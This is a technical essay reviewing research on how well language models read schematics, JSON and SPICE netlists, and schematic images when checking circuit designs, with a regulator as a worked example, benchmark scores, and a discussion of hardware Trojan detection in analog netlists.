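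  (property "Reference" "U1"))
(symbol (lib_id "Device:R") (at 100.33 50.8 0)
  (property "Reference" "R1") (property "Value" "31.6k"))
(symbol (lib_id "Device:R") (at 100.33 66.04 0)
  (property "Reference" "R2") (property "Value" "10k"))
```

R1's symbol is at y = 50.8 mm on the page, and the first entry puts a resistor's pin 2 at y = −3.81 mm relative to the symbol's centre. The y-axis points up in the symbol library but down on the page, so the pin is at y = 50.8 + 3.81 = 54.61 mm. The second wire starts there and ends at (100.33, 58.42), where it meets the other two wires.

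To recover the whole net, a reader has to combine nine entries: three placed symbols, three pin definitions and three wires. The reader has to calculate three pin positions and match six wire ends. (The junction entry adds the dot where the wires meet.) A rotated symbol needs another calculation, and in a real file the entries can be thousands of lines apart.

KiCad's manual, *Schematic Creation and Editing*, warns that a wire connects to a pin or another wire only if their ends coincide exactly. If the second wire started at 54.60, R1 would have no connection to the feedback pin, though the drawing would look the same. Files from before KiCad 6 are even harder to read because their pin definitions are in a separate library file that the monitor may not have.

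KiCad can do all this matching itself. In a netlist that it exports, the same net takes four lines. The layout here follows an example from SKiDL, a Python library that writes such files:

```
(net (code 3) (name "Net-(U1-FB)")
  (node (ref R1) (pin 2))
  (node (ref R2) (pin 1))
  (node (ref U1) (pin 4)))
```

The JSON version in PCB-QA uses a layout from Circuit-Synth, another Python library. For this net it would contain:

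```json
{
  "name": "regulator",
  "components": {
    "U1": {"symbol": "Regulator", "ref": "U1"},
    "R1": {"symbol": "Device:R", "ref": "R1", "value": "31.6k"},
    "R2": {"symbol": "Device:R", "ref": "R2", "value": "10k"}
  },
  "nets": {
    "Net-(U1-FB)": [
      {"component": "U1", "pin": {"number": "4", "name": "FB"}},
      {"component": "R1", "pin": {"number": "2"}},
      {"component": "R2", "pin": {"number": "1"}}
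    ]
  }
}
```

In either list, one entry names all three pins, so a reader needs no coordinates. However, an older way of writing a pin in the JSON layout uses a `pin_id`, and in Circuit-Synth's own example, `pin_id` 0 is the pin numbered 1 on the package. A model that reads `pin_id` as the package number will be off by one on every pin. A monitor's software should write the package number, which is the one in the datasheet.

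### 480 questions about eight boards

The boards in PCB-QA are real open-source projects. The smallest is a fan controller with 25 components and 15 nets, and the one with the most components is a solar-powered farming rover with 262 components and 223 nets. A third of the questions are about connections, such as whether U1 connects to ground. Another third need a fact from a component's datasheet, such as its maximum operating temperature. The rest are about a simulation of the circuit, such as whether a control signal stays at 0 V throughout.

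The KiCad set contained two exported netlists, one like the netlist above and one for ngspice, a SPICE simulator. The study therefore didn't test the coordinate-based file that KiCad saves. The JSON set contained the converted netlist and, instead of the simulator's input, the voltages and currents from a finished simulation.

The PDF result is weak evidence about how well GPT-5.4 Nano reads drawings. A schematic contains no simulation results, so the model could not find the answers to the simulation questions in the PDF, and it got 33% of them right. It got 40% of the datasheet questions right, apparently without the datasheets. Only the connection questions tested how well the model read the drawing, and it got 57% of those right.

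A program that always answered "yes" would have beaten the model, because the answers were unbalanced. Judging from the published scores, the right answer was "yes" for about 64% of the full set and about three quarters of the connection questions in the PDF trial.

GPT-5.4 Nano seldom answered "yes". Across the PDF trial, it answered "yes" to only 17% of the questions where that was correct (its recall), though 93% of its "yes" answers were right. It probably answered "no" whenever it couldn't find the fact. An unfounded "no" is a false alarm when the question is whether R2 connects to ground, but it lets a bad board pass when the question is whether the output net touches anything it shouldn't. A monitor's prompt should allow "not found" as a separate answer and ask for the names of the pins.

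When given text files, all four models did better with JSON than with KiCad files. The table gives the percentage of the 480 questions that each model answered correctly, with recall in brackets.

| Model | KiCad exports | JSON set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 86 (80) | 93 (92) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79 (70) | 90 (87) |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 55 (29) | 88 (84) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48 (33) | 84 (78) |

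Llama's scores leave out the farming rover, whose files it rejected. With JSON, the models did best on questions about connections and almost as well on questions about simulation results. They did notably worse on datasheet questions, which required searching through documents.

GPT-5.4 Nano's two scores in this table exactly match those the paper gives for its trial on a quarter of the questions. Another table gives 48% and 89% for that quarter, so the trial's three figures may not all come from the same questions, though the gap is large either way.

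### Format or extra information

Srinivasan, Turnbull and colleagues also mixed the two sets, again on a quarter of the questions. This is the most informative part of the study because it separates the netlist's format from the simulation results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | KiCad netlist, no results | KiCad netlist, results | JSON netlist, no results | JSON netlist, results |
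|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 83 | 83 | 70 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75 | 79 | 69 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 48 | 60 | 68 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45 | 62 | 53 | 79 |

Without the simulation results, switching to the JSON netlist lowered the scores of the two best models and raised those of the two weaker ones. Gemini lost 13 points, or about 16 of the 120 questions, and Claude lost six points.

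Adding the results to the JSON netlist then raised every model's score by 21 to 26 points. A rough calculation suggests that most of this gain could come from having the answers in the file. The simulation questions are a third of the total, and about two thirds of their answers in this quarter are "yes". A model that answered "no" to every simulation question for lack of data would score 22 points lower than one that looked up every answer.

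The results don't explain the whole gap either. When both versions included them, the JSON netlist still beat KiCad's by 9 points for Gemini, 12 for Claude, 17 for Llama and 29 for GPT-5.4 Nano. Some of this gap may come from the filtering software. The complete files of the larger boards ran to about 100,000 tokens, so the researchers gave the models tools that pick out the parts relevant to a question, and those tools work differently on the two formats. If a tool dropped lines needed for the answer, the model would seem to have failed to read them.

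The paper doesn't break down its results for the KiCad files by question type, so it's unclear whether JSON helped with connections. The result for connections would be the most useful one for a monitor. A fair test would use only the connection questions, give the models the same nets in both formats and apply the same filter.

### What the JSON leaves out

The researchers removed positions and symbol graphics from the JSON to avoid distracting the model. This is sensible for questions about connections, but engineers use position to show what a part is for. A board may have thirty capacitors between the 3.3 V supply and ground, each meant to steady the supply of one chip. Engineers usually draw each capacitor next to its chip, but all thirty look alike in the list of nets. To check whether any chip lacks one, a monitor needs the drawing or the positions on the finished board.

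The layout also makes a component's value optional, so a valid file can omit R1's 31.6 kΩ. A monitor given that file could confirm every connection but would miss the most important number. KiCad can also mark a part "do not populate", meaning the factory leaves it off the board, but Circuit-Synth's layout has no dedicated field for this. If R2 had that mark, the regulator's output would fall to 0.8 V even though the netlist looked complete. The conversion should copy these marks, and the monitor should compare them with the parts list.

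The simulation leaves out more. PCB-QA's script ignores integrated circuits, so it would omit the regulator. If R1 were 41.2 kΩ by mistake, the real board would produce 0.8 × (1 + 41.2/10), or 4.10 V. In a simulation without the regulator, the supply would be at 0 V if nothing else drove it, or at exactly 3.3 V if someone had put an ideal source in the regulator's place. That 3.3 V would only repeat the assumption, so it wouldn't reveal the error in R1. The feedback voltage would be more useful, because at 3.3 × 10/51.2, or 0.64 V, it would be well below the 0.8 V reference.

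The simulated file should therefore come with a list of the parts the script left out and the sources it added. Some nets may also be missing from the results, and a monitor shouldn't treat a missing net as 0 V.

Even a complete set of results has to be interpreted carefully. One question in PCB-QA is whether a signal stays at 0 V "during the entire simulation", and the suggested method is to average roughly the last ten of 108 data points. That average was 3.46 V, which is enough to show that the answer is "no". An average of 0 V wouldn't have established a "yes", because the signal might have spiked earlier.

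### When a drawing misleads

A PDF has all the positions and notes, but it can be misleading about connections. Two wires that cross in a KiCad schematic don't join unless there is a dot at the crossing. The dot may be only a few pixels wide, and it shows whether the feedback wire passes over another signal or is shorted to it.

Two wires with the same label also belong to the same net, even if they don't touch. In KiCad, a local label works within one sheet and a global label works across all of them. Power symbols, such as the small arrow or bar for a supply, also connect across sheets. The text beside the symbol sets the net, so two identical arrows with different text are separate supplies. A common mistake is to label the same supply "+3V3" in one place and "+3.3V" in another, which creates two nets. Listing every net that has only one pin is a quick way to find labels that were meant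 to match.

The rules differ between programs. In Altium Designer, a commercial alternative to KiCad, *Creating Circuit Connectivity in Your Schematics* explains that net labels join across sheets only if a project setting makes them global. The same PDF can therefore describe two different circuits, depending on a setting it doesn't show. Programs can also behave differently from their manuals. A KiCad user's bug report, *Local labels create connections between top level sheets*, describes local labels that joined nets on separate sheets.

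Hidden pins are the hardest case for a reader because the drawing doesn't show them. Some older chip symbols hide the power pins to save space, and KiCad connects each hidden pin to the net with the same name. A hidden pin called VCC joins the VCC net, even if the designer meant to run that chip from another supply. KiCad's *Library Conventions* generally forbid hidden pins in new symbols because of these accidental connections, but old designs still contain them.

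Some marks look electrical but connect nothing. A plain graphic line can resemble a wire. The short diagonal strokes where wires enter a bus (a thick line that stands for a group of signals) are also decorative, and the labels make the actual connections.

An exported netlist settles all of these questions, because the software applies its own rules to produce it. If the monitor has the KiCad project, it should export the netlist itself:

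```
kicad-cli sch export netlist board.kicad_sch
```

The drawing is still worth comparing with the netlist, because human reviewers usually approve the drawing but the board follows the netlist. A connection that appears in only one of them deserves a flag, even if it turns out to be harmless.

KiCad's electrical rules check also catches many of these problems, such as unconnected pins, off-grid wire ends and two names on one net. But a project can turn off individual warnings. Designers can also add a PWR_FLAG symbol, which marks a net as powered and removes the warning about a missing power source. A monitor should run the check with its own settings and trace each flagged net to a real source, such as a connector.

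### Reading real schematics

Sometimes only the drawing is available, for example when a supplier won't share its design files. In *OmniSch*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a circuit models can recover from the drawing alone. They collected 1,854 schematics from open-source hardware projects and redrew them with software that recorded the position and meaning of every mark. The drawings average 59 symbols, and the largest has 440.

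Each model received a picture and had to return all the symbols, pins and nets. The table gives results on real schematics as F1 scores, which combine the share of items found with the share of answers that were right. The score for values covers only the symbols that the model found.

| Reader | Symbols | Values | Nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
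| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Human engineer | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The paper's text gives 0.27 as the best net score by a model, but its table lists 0.42 for Qwen. Both are far below the engineer's score. The poor scores for values are just as much of a problem for checking the regulator, since a monitor that misreads a 31.6k resistor value can't check the output voltage even if it follows every wire.

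The models could often name a part but could not locate it. When Lu and colleagues required the model's box to overlap the symbol's true position, every language model scored close to zero. A conventional image detector trained on these drawings scored 0.88 on the same measure, and the system built around it recovered nets with a score of 0.59.

Scores depended heavily on image quality and prompting. On low-resolution copies, GPT-5.2's net score fell from 0.20 to 0.06. With example schematics in the prompt, Claude's rose from 0.17 to 0.56 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 0.27 to 0.75. But Gemini's pass rate, presumably the share of its outputs complete enough to score, fell from 65% to 32%, so its higher score may reflect easier drawings.

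The researchers also let models crop and enlarge the image to answer one question at a time. When Gemini 3.1 Pro started from a box around the right part of the drawing, it named 89% of the nets correctly. That box came from the answer key, which a monitor doesn't have, but a trained detector could supply the box instead. This suggests that much of the difficulty is finding the right place on a crowded page. As with renders, a monitor needs cropping tools and should receive each sheet at full resolution.

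In *PCBnet*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected more than 300 board designs and built specialised software that works in stages. Trained networks locate the components, text and wires. Geometric rules then attach pins to wires and labels to parts, and language models correct the text that the software read with low confidence.

The system scored 94.54% on finding components and 98.57% on reading text, but it recovered only 84.47% of the connections between pins. To recover a connection, it has to read both pins, the wire between them and often a label correctly, so one mistake can make the connection wrong. At that rate, about 31 connections would be missing or wrong on a board with 200. A monitor that compared this result with the specification would have to distinguish any real discrepancy from about 31 false ones.

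On the same test, Gemini 3 Pro found 9.26% of the connections, GPT-5.4 found 8.74% and Claude Opus 4.6 found 7.91%. The paper describes the prompts only briefly, and newer models may do better, but the scores are consistent with OmniSch's conclusion that a single look at a full page isn't enough.

Character recognition confuses 1 with l and 0 with O, so PCBnet uses naming conventions to guess doubtful labels, which raised its accuracy on text. But if the drawing itself has an O where the matching label has a 0, the correction could give both the same name and make a connection that is broken on the real board appear intact. The monitor should keep the uncorrected reading alongside the corrected one and examine any label where the difference would change a net.

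### Separating crossed wires

Software that traces wires in an image tends to treat touching lines as one conductor, which is wrong at every crossing without a dot. *SINA* (Aldowaish, Karumanchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a converter with a separate step for these crossings. It first erases the components and junction dots, then looks for perpendicular lines that still intersect. For each crossing, it makes two copies of the image, cutting a different wire in each and leaving the other whole. Markers at the cut ends record where the missing piece belongs. The software then traces both copies and merges the results, which keeps each wire continuous and separate from the other.

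SINA found 87% of the crossings in the researchers' test and reported no false ones. Each crossing it misses can join two separate nets. If the misses are independent, the chance of finding every crossing on a page with ten is 0.87¹⁰, or about 25%.

SINA's headline accuracy of 96.67% comes from 40 drawings of circuits inside chips, none with crossing wires. The researchers left out drawings with crossings so that they could compare SINA with an older program that can't handle them. The figure is the product of separate scores for text, components and structure. SINA got all the connections right in 37 of the 40 circuits, and 36 also behaved correctly in simulation. For board schematics, the paper reports how well SINA finds components and pins but gives no score for complete netlists.

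In the one circuit that had the right connections but the wrong behaviour, SINA had swapped the names R1 and R2. A comparison of the connections alone did not detect the swap, because there was still a resistor in each place. In the regulator, the same swap would give an output of 0.8 × (1 + 10/31.6), or 1.05 V, instead of 3.33 V. The check therefore has to include the component values or simulate the circuit.

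### From connections to voltages

A monitor has to recover the netlist and then work out what the circuit does. *CircuitSense* (Akbari, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested both steps on 8,006 problems. The three large commercial models averaged over 85% on perception, which covers counting components, identifying connections and recognising a circuit's purpose. Gemini 2.5 Pro got every connection question right, while GPT-4o got 70%.

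These scores come from much simpler drawings than those in OmniSch and PCBnet, so the results need not conflict. CircuitSense's generated circuits have at most 12 to 15 components, a small fraction of the number on a typical board. A model that reads a textbook circuit perfectly may still fail on a full page, so a monitor could do better by reading one functional block at a time, provided it also checks the nets that cross between blocks.

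The second step was to derive a formula for the circuit's output from the picture, such as Vout = Vref(1 + R1/R2) for the regulator. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 19% of 5,020 generated circuits, and no other model exceeded 7%. On textbook problems without answer choices, Gemini scored 70%. Akbari and colleagues conclude that models rely on remembered patterns. Some of the gap may instead reflect harder problems, since the two sets asked for different kinds of answer.

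They also divided 100 of Gemini's attempts into steps. Gemini identified the components in 97% of the attempts and gave the correct formula for the voltage divider formed by R1 and R2 in 39%. The final answer was correct in 55%, so Gemini sometimes reached it in a way that was not counted as correct in the step-by-step marking.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much better at algebra, so the 19% figure is probably out of date. Better algebra won't fix the errors in reading crowded drawings. For the regulator, a monitor can avoid both kinds of error by taking R1 and R2 from the exported netlist and the formula and Vref from the datasheet, then using ordinary code to calculate the 3.328 V.

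## SPICE netlists as text and as connection graphs

KiCad's own netlist has one entry for each net and lists the pins on it. A SPICE netlist, which a simulator reads to calculate voltages and currents, instead has one line for each component and lists the nets that the component connects to. Both files contain the same connections, but a monitor has to search the whole SPICE file to find out which pins share a net.

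### A regulator in SPICE

A chip maker usually supplies the model of a regulator ready-made. This version builds a simple one from separate parts, with an idealised amplifier:

```
3.3 V regulator
VIN   in   0     5
VREF  ref  0     0.8
R1    out  fb    31.6k
R2    fb   0     10k
X1    fb   ref   gate  AMP
M1    out  gate  in    in   PPASS  W=10m L=1u
RL    out  0     330

.subckt AMP plus minus drive
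E1    drive 0  plus minus  10000
.ends

.model PPASS PMOS (VTO=-0.7 KP=50u)
.op
.end
```

The simulator treats the first line as a title. On later lines, the first letter of a component's name gives its type: V for a voltage source, R for a resistor, M for a MOSFET transistor and X for a subcircuit, a block that the file defines once and can reuse. The names of the nets (called nodes in SPICE manuals) come next, and net 0 is always ground. The line ends with a value or a model name.

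The order of the nets determines which terminal each one connects to, as Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *NetlistBench*, a benchmark of how well language models read and edit these files. For a MOSFET, the order is drain, gate, source and body, so M1's drain is on `out` and its gate is on `gate`. For X1, the order must match the `.subckt` line, so `fb` goes to the amplifier's plus input and `ref` to its minus input.

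If X1's line began with `ref fb` instead, the file would contain the same components and the same names, but the feedback would push the output away from 3.3 V. A real circuit would end up near 0 V or near 5 V. But the equations still have a solution near 3.33 V, and the static analysis that `.op` requests can return it, so a simulation that raises the supply gradually from zero is a better check.

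R1 and the amplifier connect only because `fb` appears on both of their lines. If R1's line had `fb1` instead, the netlist would still be valid SPICE, but one end of R1 would be unconnected. The feedback voltage would fall to zero, and the regulator would turn fully on and put almost 5 V on the 3.3 V supply. A list of single-pin nets would show `fb1` immediately.

The suffixes on values can also mislead a reader. SPICE ignores case, so a resistor value of `10M` means 10 milliohms, and 10 megohms is written `10MEG`. A model that reads `M` as mega, as engineers normally do, overestimates the resistance by a factor of a billion.

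### The same circuit as a graph

In this drawing, square brackets mark the devices and round brackets mark the nets. The words on the lines are the terminals.

```
(0)--[VIN]--(in)--source,body--[M1]--drain--(out)--[RL]--(0)
                                |             |
                               gate          [R1]
                                |             |
                              (gate)         (fb)--[R2]--(0)
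                                |             |
                              drive          plus
                                |             |
                                +----[X1]-----+
                                      |
                                    minus
                                      |
                                    (ref)--[VREF]--(0)
```

Ground appears four times to keep the lines from crossing, but it is a single net. Every line joins a device to a net, never two devices or two nets, so the graph is bipartite.

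The feedback loop is easy to see here. It runs from `out` through R1 to `fb`, through the amplifier to `gate`, and through M1 back to `out`. In the text, a reader has to find it by matching names across three lines. Engineers usually prefer a schematic for this reason. Sony AI's *Advancing Analog Design with AI* (2025) describes a language model that redraws netlists as schematics.

### What models read correctly

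Ma and colleagues' benchmark, published in August 2026, has 2,342 cases in 24 task families. In 800 cases a model answers a question about a netlist, and in the other 1,542 it makes a requested change to one. The circuits are small blocks from inside analog chips. Most have no subcircuits, and the largest of those has 69 devices. The rest have three or four subcircuits each.

The researchers tested six models with reasoning turned off: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two Qwen models. They also ran DeepSeek with reasoning on. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each question type, with 100 cases per type.

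| Question | Range of the six | Claude | DeepSeek | DeepSeek, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A device's stated parameter | 99–100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| A device's nets, in order | 99–100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A subcircuit's ports | 99–100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Which net goes to which port | 65–100 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Which net is on a named terminal | 6–99 | 99 | 82 | 100 |
| Everything on one net | 15–98 | 98 | 53 | 96 |
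| A terminal's neighbours | 2–97 | 97 | 12 | 93 |
| Are two netlists equivalent? | 49–90 | 90 | 49 | 97 |
| All questions | 55–98 | 98 | 74 | 98 |

All six models copied parameters and lists of nets from single lines almost perfectly. They also did well at listing a subcircuit's ports, which are on its `.subckt` line. Finding the net on a transistor's gate takes one more step, because the model has to know that the gate comes second. One Qwen model scored 100% when listing a transistor's nets in order but only 6% when matching them to named terminals.

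To name a terminal's neighbours, a model has to find the terminal's net and then every other line that mentions that net. Claude answered 97% of these questions correctly, but no other model without reasoning got more than 20% right. In the regulator example, a model that can't do this might read R1's value correctly but not notice that R1 and R2 form a divider.

In the equivalence question, a model must say whether two netlists describe the same circuit after someone has consistently renamed the devices and nets. Three of the six models scored between 49% and 56% on this yes-or-no question, about what guessing would give if the two answers were equally common.

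Most of the difference came from reasoning, which raised DeepSeek's total on these questions from 74% to 98% and its equivalence score from 49% to 97%. In a smaller test with 30 cases per family, Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning reached 95% overall but only 73% on equivalence. Prompting the models to work step by step helped less than using their built-in reasoning mode. DeepSeek scored 87% with the prompt and 100% with the built-in mode.

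None of these models is among the leading ones at the end of 2026, so a current monitor with reasoning enabled should be able to read a circuit of this size almost perfectly. Ma and colleagues did not test circuits with thousands of devices, or SPICE features that their netlists don't use.

### Why long chains still fail

Editing was harder, even with reasoning. DeepSeek with reasoning succeeded on 74% of tasks with three dependent edits and 31% of tasks with 15. Claude without reasoning fell from 80% to 26%. A task counted as correct only if the whole netlist matched the expected one.

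Accumulated small errors are enough to explain the decline. If each edit succeeds with probability p and the errors are independent, a chain of n edits succeeds with probability pⁿ. DeepSeek's two scores correspond to a p of 0.90 for three edits and 0.92 for 15, so its individual edits were no less reliable in the longer chain.

A monitor mostly reads, but it can have the same problem when following a signal across a circuit. DeepSeek with reasoning named a terminal's neighbours correctly 93% of the time. If tracing a path took 15 such answers, it would get the whole path right about a third of the time (0.93¹⁵ ≈ 0.34). A leading model would do better, but large circuits can have much longer paths.

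Ordinary code avoids the problem. Once a parser has split the file into devices and terminals, a few lines build the graph:

```python
nets = {}
for device in devices:
    for terminal, net in device.terminals:
        nets.setdefault(net, []).append((device.name, terminal))
```

For the regulator, `nets["fb"]` then returns one end of R1, one end of R2 and X1's plus input. The monitor can look up any net and interpret its connections.

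A language model can also write code to recognise larger patterns. *GENIE-ASI*, a method from Sony AI, starts with a few netlists with labelled functional blocks. The model first writes instructions for finding each kind of block, then turns them into a Python program that runs on new netlists. The program's F1 score was 1.0 on simple structures, 0.81 on moderately complex ones and 0.31 on the most complex.

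A monitor could use such a program to sort a netlist into known blocks and then inspect any device that belongs to none of them. At 0.31, however, the program would misidentify so much of a complex circuit that the leftover devices would be of little use in deciding what to inspect.

### Rewriting SPICE as Python

Language models are trained on far more Python than SPICE, so Ma and colleagues tried describing circuits in PySpice, a Python library. The effect was weak, with DeepSeek's overall score rising from 52% to 58% on 718 cases and Qwen3.6-Flash's staying at 45%. On the reading questions alone, the two models gained two and three points.

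PySpice keeps the features that make SPICE hard to read. R1 becomes `circuit.R(1, 'out', 'fb', 31.6@u_kΩ)`, and it still connects to the amplifier only because `'fb'` appears again on another line. The node names still have to be in the right order.

The experiment may also be weak evidence about reading, because the researchers describe PySpice as an output format and the answers to the reading questions were in JSON either way. The results for single task families are noisy. DeepSeek, with SPICE and no reasoning, succeeded on 44% of the three-edit tasks in the full benchmark but on only 13% of the 30 in this smaller set.

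When the same two models used reasoning instead of PySpice, they reached 81% and 85% on these cases. If a monitor reads SPICE poorly, turning on its reasoning mode is therefore a better first step than translating the file. A list of nets, like the one the short script builds, changes the representation more than PySpice does because it shows the connections explicitly.

### Facts outside the file

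Ma and colleagues list several kinds of SPICE syntax that their benchmark barely covers or leaves out. Each can leave information that determines whether the circuit works outside the text that a monitor reads.

Companies often keep subcircuits and models in shared libraries, which a netlist loads with a line such as `.include amps.lib`. If the regulator's file did this, X1 would still refer to the subcircuit `AMP`, but the order of its ports would be in the library, so the monitor couldn't tell from the main file whether `fb` went to the plus or the minus input. A different version of the library could also change the circuit while the main file stayed the same. The monitor's software should insert every included file before the model reads the netlist, record which versions it used, and stop if a file is missing.

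Symbolic parameters do the same to values. A designer can write R1 as

```
.param RTOP=31.6k
R1  out  fb  {RTOP}
```

and the `.param` line can be anywhere, including in another file. It can also contain a formula that depends on other parameters, and a subcircuit can receive a different value each time the netlist uses it. A model that reads only R1's line sees a name where the output voltage depends on a number. If `RTOP` is 41.2k, the output is 4.10 V. The simulator has to evaluate every parameter before it can run, so the monitor should take each device's final value from the simulator instead of working it out from the text.

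The `.model` line, or model card, sets a device's behaviour. M1's own line gives its width and length, but its threshold voltage, −0.7 V, is in the card for `PPASS`. Whether M1 can supply enough current depends on that voltage and other values in the card. This card has two parameters, but one for a modern chip process can have hundreds, with names that mean little without the manual. Software can compare the card with the manufacturer's published version, and simulating M1 alone shows how much current it delivers at each gate voltage.

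An extracted netlist includes the resistance and capacitance of every piece of wire, which software calculates after the layout is finished and adds as extra components. These files can have millions of lines. At 20 tokens a line, a million lines would take 20 million tokens, so the monitor could read only a small part at a time.

Extraction also splits nets, so connected parts may no longer share a name. The single net `fb` might become `fb:1`, `fb:2` and so on, with a tiny resistor between each piece and the next, leaving R1 and the amplifier with no name in common. Software must merge the pieces back into one net before comparing the file with the schematic. It can keep a separate list of the largest added resistances and capacitances, because a long thin wire can stop a circuit from working properly even when all the connections are right.

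The benchmark also provides little evidence about sources controlled by a formula, such as E1 in the amplifier, or commands that work in only one simulator. Ma and colleagues warn against applying their results to power circuits, which include voltage regulators. The regulator's file is short enough for a current model to read, but the benchmark gives no direct evidence that the model would read this kind of circuit correctly.

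### A canonical form

Two netlists can look different and describe the same circuit. Here are R1 and R2 in a second version of the regulator's file:

```
R2  0   fb   10000
R1  fb  out  41.2k
```

A line-by-line comparison with the original marks both resistors as changed, but only R1's value is different. R2 is the same because a resistor works in either direction and 10000 equals 10k.

Ma and colleagues grade edits by converting each netlist to a canonical form that lists every device by name, with its type, its parameters and the net on each terminal. The form also includes simulation commands and subcircuit definitions. The software converts numbers to a common notation. It ignores terminal order for resistors, capacitors and inductors but keeps it for transistors and subcircuits, where the order matters.

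Software can then compare the two records item by item. For this pair, the whole report is one line:

```
R1  value  31600 -> 41200
```

Because this line identifies the change, a monitor that receives it only has to decide whether the change is right, which for R1 means putting the new value into the output formula. If an AI system was asked to change one resistor and the report has two entries, the extra one needs an explanation. Ma and colleagues found that models omitted edits, made some twice, or altered connections they should have left alone, and the comparison catches all of these errors.

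The software has to expand included files and evaluate parameters before it compares two versions of a netlist. Otherwise, versions that both give R1 as `{RTOP}` will look identical even if the value of `RTOP` has changed.

### When the names differ

The canonical form relies on names. If a program exports the netlist again and calls the feedback net `n7` instead of `fb`, the comparison shows a change on every device connected to it, although the circuit is the same.

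Graph isomorphism removes that dependence. Two circuits are isomorphic if software can pair every device in one with a device in the other, and every net with a net, so that all the connections agree. If f is the pairing, every device d and net n must satisfy two conditions:

label(d) = label(f(d))

d touches n at terminal t ⇔ f(d) touches f(n) at terminal t

The label contains the device's type, model and parameters but not its name. The two ends of a resistor count as the same kind of terminal.

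VF2, the algorithm that Ma and colleagues used, builds the pairing one step at a time. In the regulator, M1 is the only transistor, so it must pair with the only transistor in the other file. That also pairs the nets on its drain, gate and source. The 31.6 kΩ resistor on the drain's net must then pair with a 31.6 kΩ resistor on the matching net, which pairs `fb` with its counterpart, and so on. If a pairing leads to a contradiction, the algorithm goes back and tries another. If no pairing works, the circuits are different.

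Comparing the two graphs gives only a yes or no, so if one resistor's value has changed, the result is "no" without identifying the resistor. To list the differences, the software can leave values out of the labels, pair components by type and connections, and then compare the values in each pair. If a connection has also changed, no complete pairing exists, and the software has to look for the largest part of the circuit that still matches.

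Software may be unable to identify which of several identical parts changed unless it has their names or positions. For example, if thirty capacitors all connect the same supply to ground and one has a new value, the software can report only that one of them changed.

Ignoring names can also hide an error. Suppose someone swaps the names of two nets that lead to a connector, so each signal arrives at the other's pin. If the netlist doesn't list the connector as a device, the graphs from before and after the swap still match. Ma and colleagues used VF2 only to confirm the correct answers to their equivalence questions. They graded edits by name because VF2 would have missed an unwanted renaming. A monitor should compare by name first. When it uses graph matching, it should require supplies, ground and external connections to pair with nets of the same name.

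### Ordinary bugs in analog netlists

SPICED, the study in which worked examples and rules together raised GPT-3.5's score on hardware Trojans to 93%, also tested the model on ordinary syntax errors. Chaudhuri and colleagues collected 18 kinds, such as a transistor with a missing net or a capacitor without a value. They put 12 to 18 errors into each of ten small circuits, including amplifiers and current mirrors, and gave the model a list of SPICE rules.

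GPT-3.5 found 133 of the 150 errors. It caught all 34 the researchers classed as easy, 47 of the 50 medium ones and 52 of the 66 difficult ones.

The model also raised many false alarms at first, at rates between 14% and 39% depending on the circuit. In one example, it flagged a transistor line with the nets `7 11 3 3` because 3 appears twice. The line was correct, because repeating a net is the normal way to connect two terminals in SPICE, and engineers often join a transistor's source to its body, as M1 in the regulator does.

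The researchers added a rule that a transistor's nets may repeat and made other corrections, and false-alarm rates fell to between 0% and 13%. But they refined the rules on the same netlists until there were as few false alarms as possible, so rates could be higher on new circuits.

This is weak evidence about monitoring. A simulator rejects most of these errors when it reads the file, without a language model. At least two of the 18 aren't errors. SPICE ignores capitalization, so `1K` is as valid as `1k`, and `.OPTION`, counted as a mistake for `.OPTIONS`, is the normal spelling in HSPICE, the simulator used for the Trojan tests. A file with a dozen mistakes in a few lines is also very different from one with a single plausible wrong value.

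### Malicious circuits in analog netlists

For the Trojan tests, Chaudhuri and colleagues used a small malicious circuit known from earlier research, which does nothing until a particular condition activates it. The rules in the prompt tell the model how to use the simulation logs that came with each netlist:

1. Find the input voltages at which the circuit's output exceeds its specification, and treat the Trojan as active there.
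2. Look for nets inside the circuit whose voltages behave differently at those inputs, and for the nets with the largest jumps.
3. Look for transistors whose current surges at the same inputs.

The model then uses these clues and the netlist to name the Trojan's components and the nets it affects. All the scores are multiples of one seventh, so each Trojan apparently had seven components. GPT-3.5 named none of the seven in 10 of the 30 netlists when given only the rules, and in 5 when given only the examples. With both, it always named at least one.

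The researchers tried two versions of step 2, one that accepts a net if it meets either test and one that requires both. The stricter version should never find an affected net that the looser one misses. Yet on one netlist, the share of affected nets that the model found rose from 67% with the looser rule to 100% with the stricter one, so the model evidently wasn't applying the rules exactly. All three steps compare numbers in a table, so ordinary code could do them and leave the model to judge whether the suspicious components have a legitimate purpose.

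All 30 test netlists contained a Trojan. A model that always reported one would have scored perfectly on detection, so the study doesn't show how often GPT-3.5 would flag a clean circuit. The harder task of identifying the affected parts gives better evidence. When GPT-3.5 was given rules and examples, about 90% of the nets it flagged were affected under the looser scoring rule, and 86% under the stricter one.

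The method also misses the Trojan if no input in the simulation logs activates it, because the output then stays within its specification and the first step finds nothing. Simulating a wider range of inputs helps, but nobody can simulate every condition. Comparing the netlist with one exported from the approved schematic avoids this problem, because the seven extra components appear as differences whether or not they are active. This comparison works only if the schematic is free of the Trojan.

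Chaudhuri and colleagues extended the method in 2025 as SPICED+, which removes suspected Trojans as well as finding them. *Large Language Models and Attention-Based AI for Hardware Design and Security* (Ghimire, Mirfasihi and colleagues, 2026) describes SPICED+ as a loop in which the language model identifies suspicious components and corrects the netlist, HSPICE simulates the new version, and a confidence score guides the next round. The paper reports that SPICED+ identified 93.3% of the malicious components on average, about the same as the original method, and had a mitigation rate of 94.6%.

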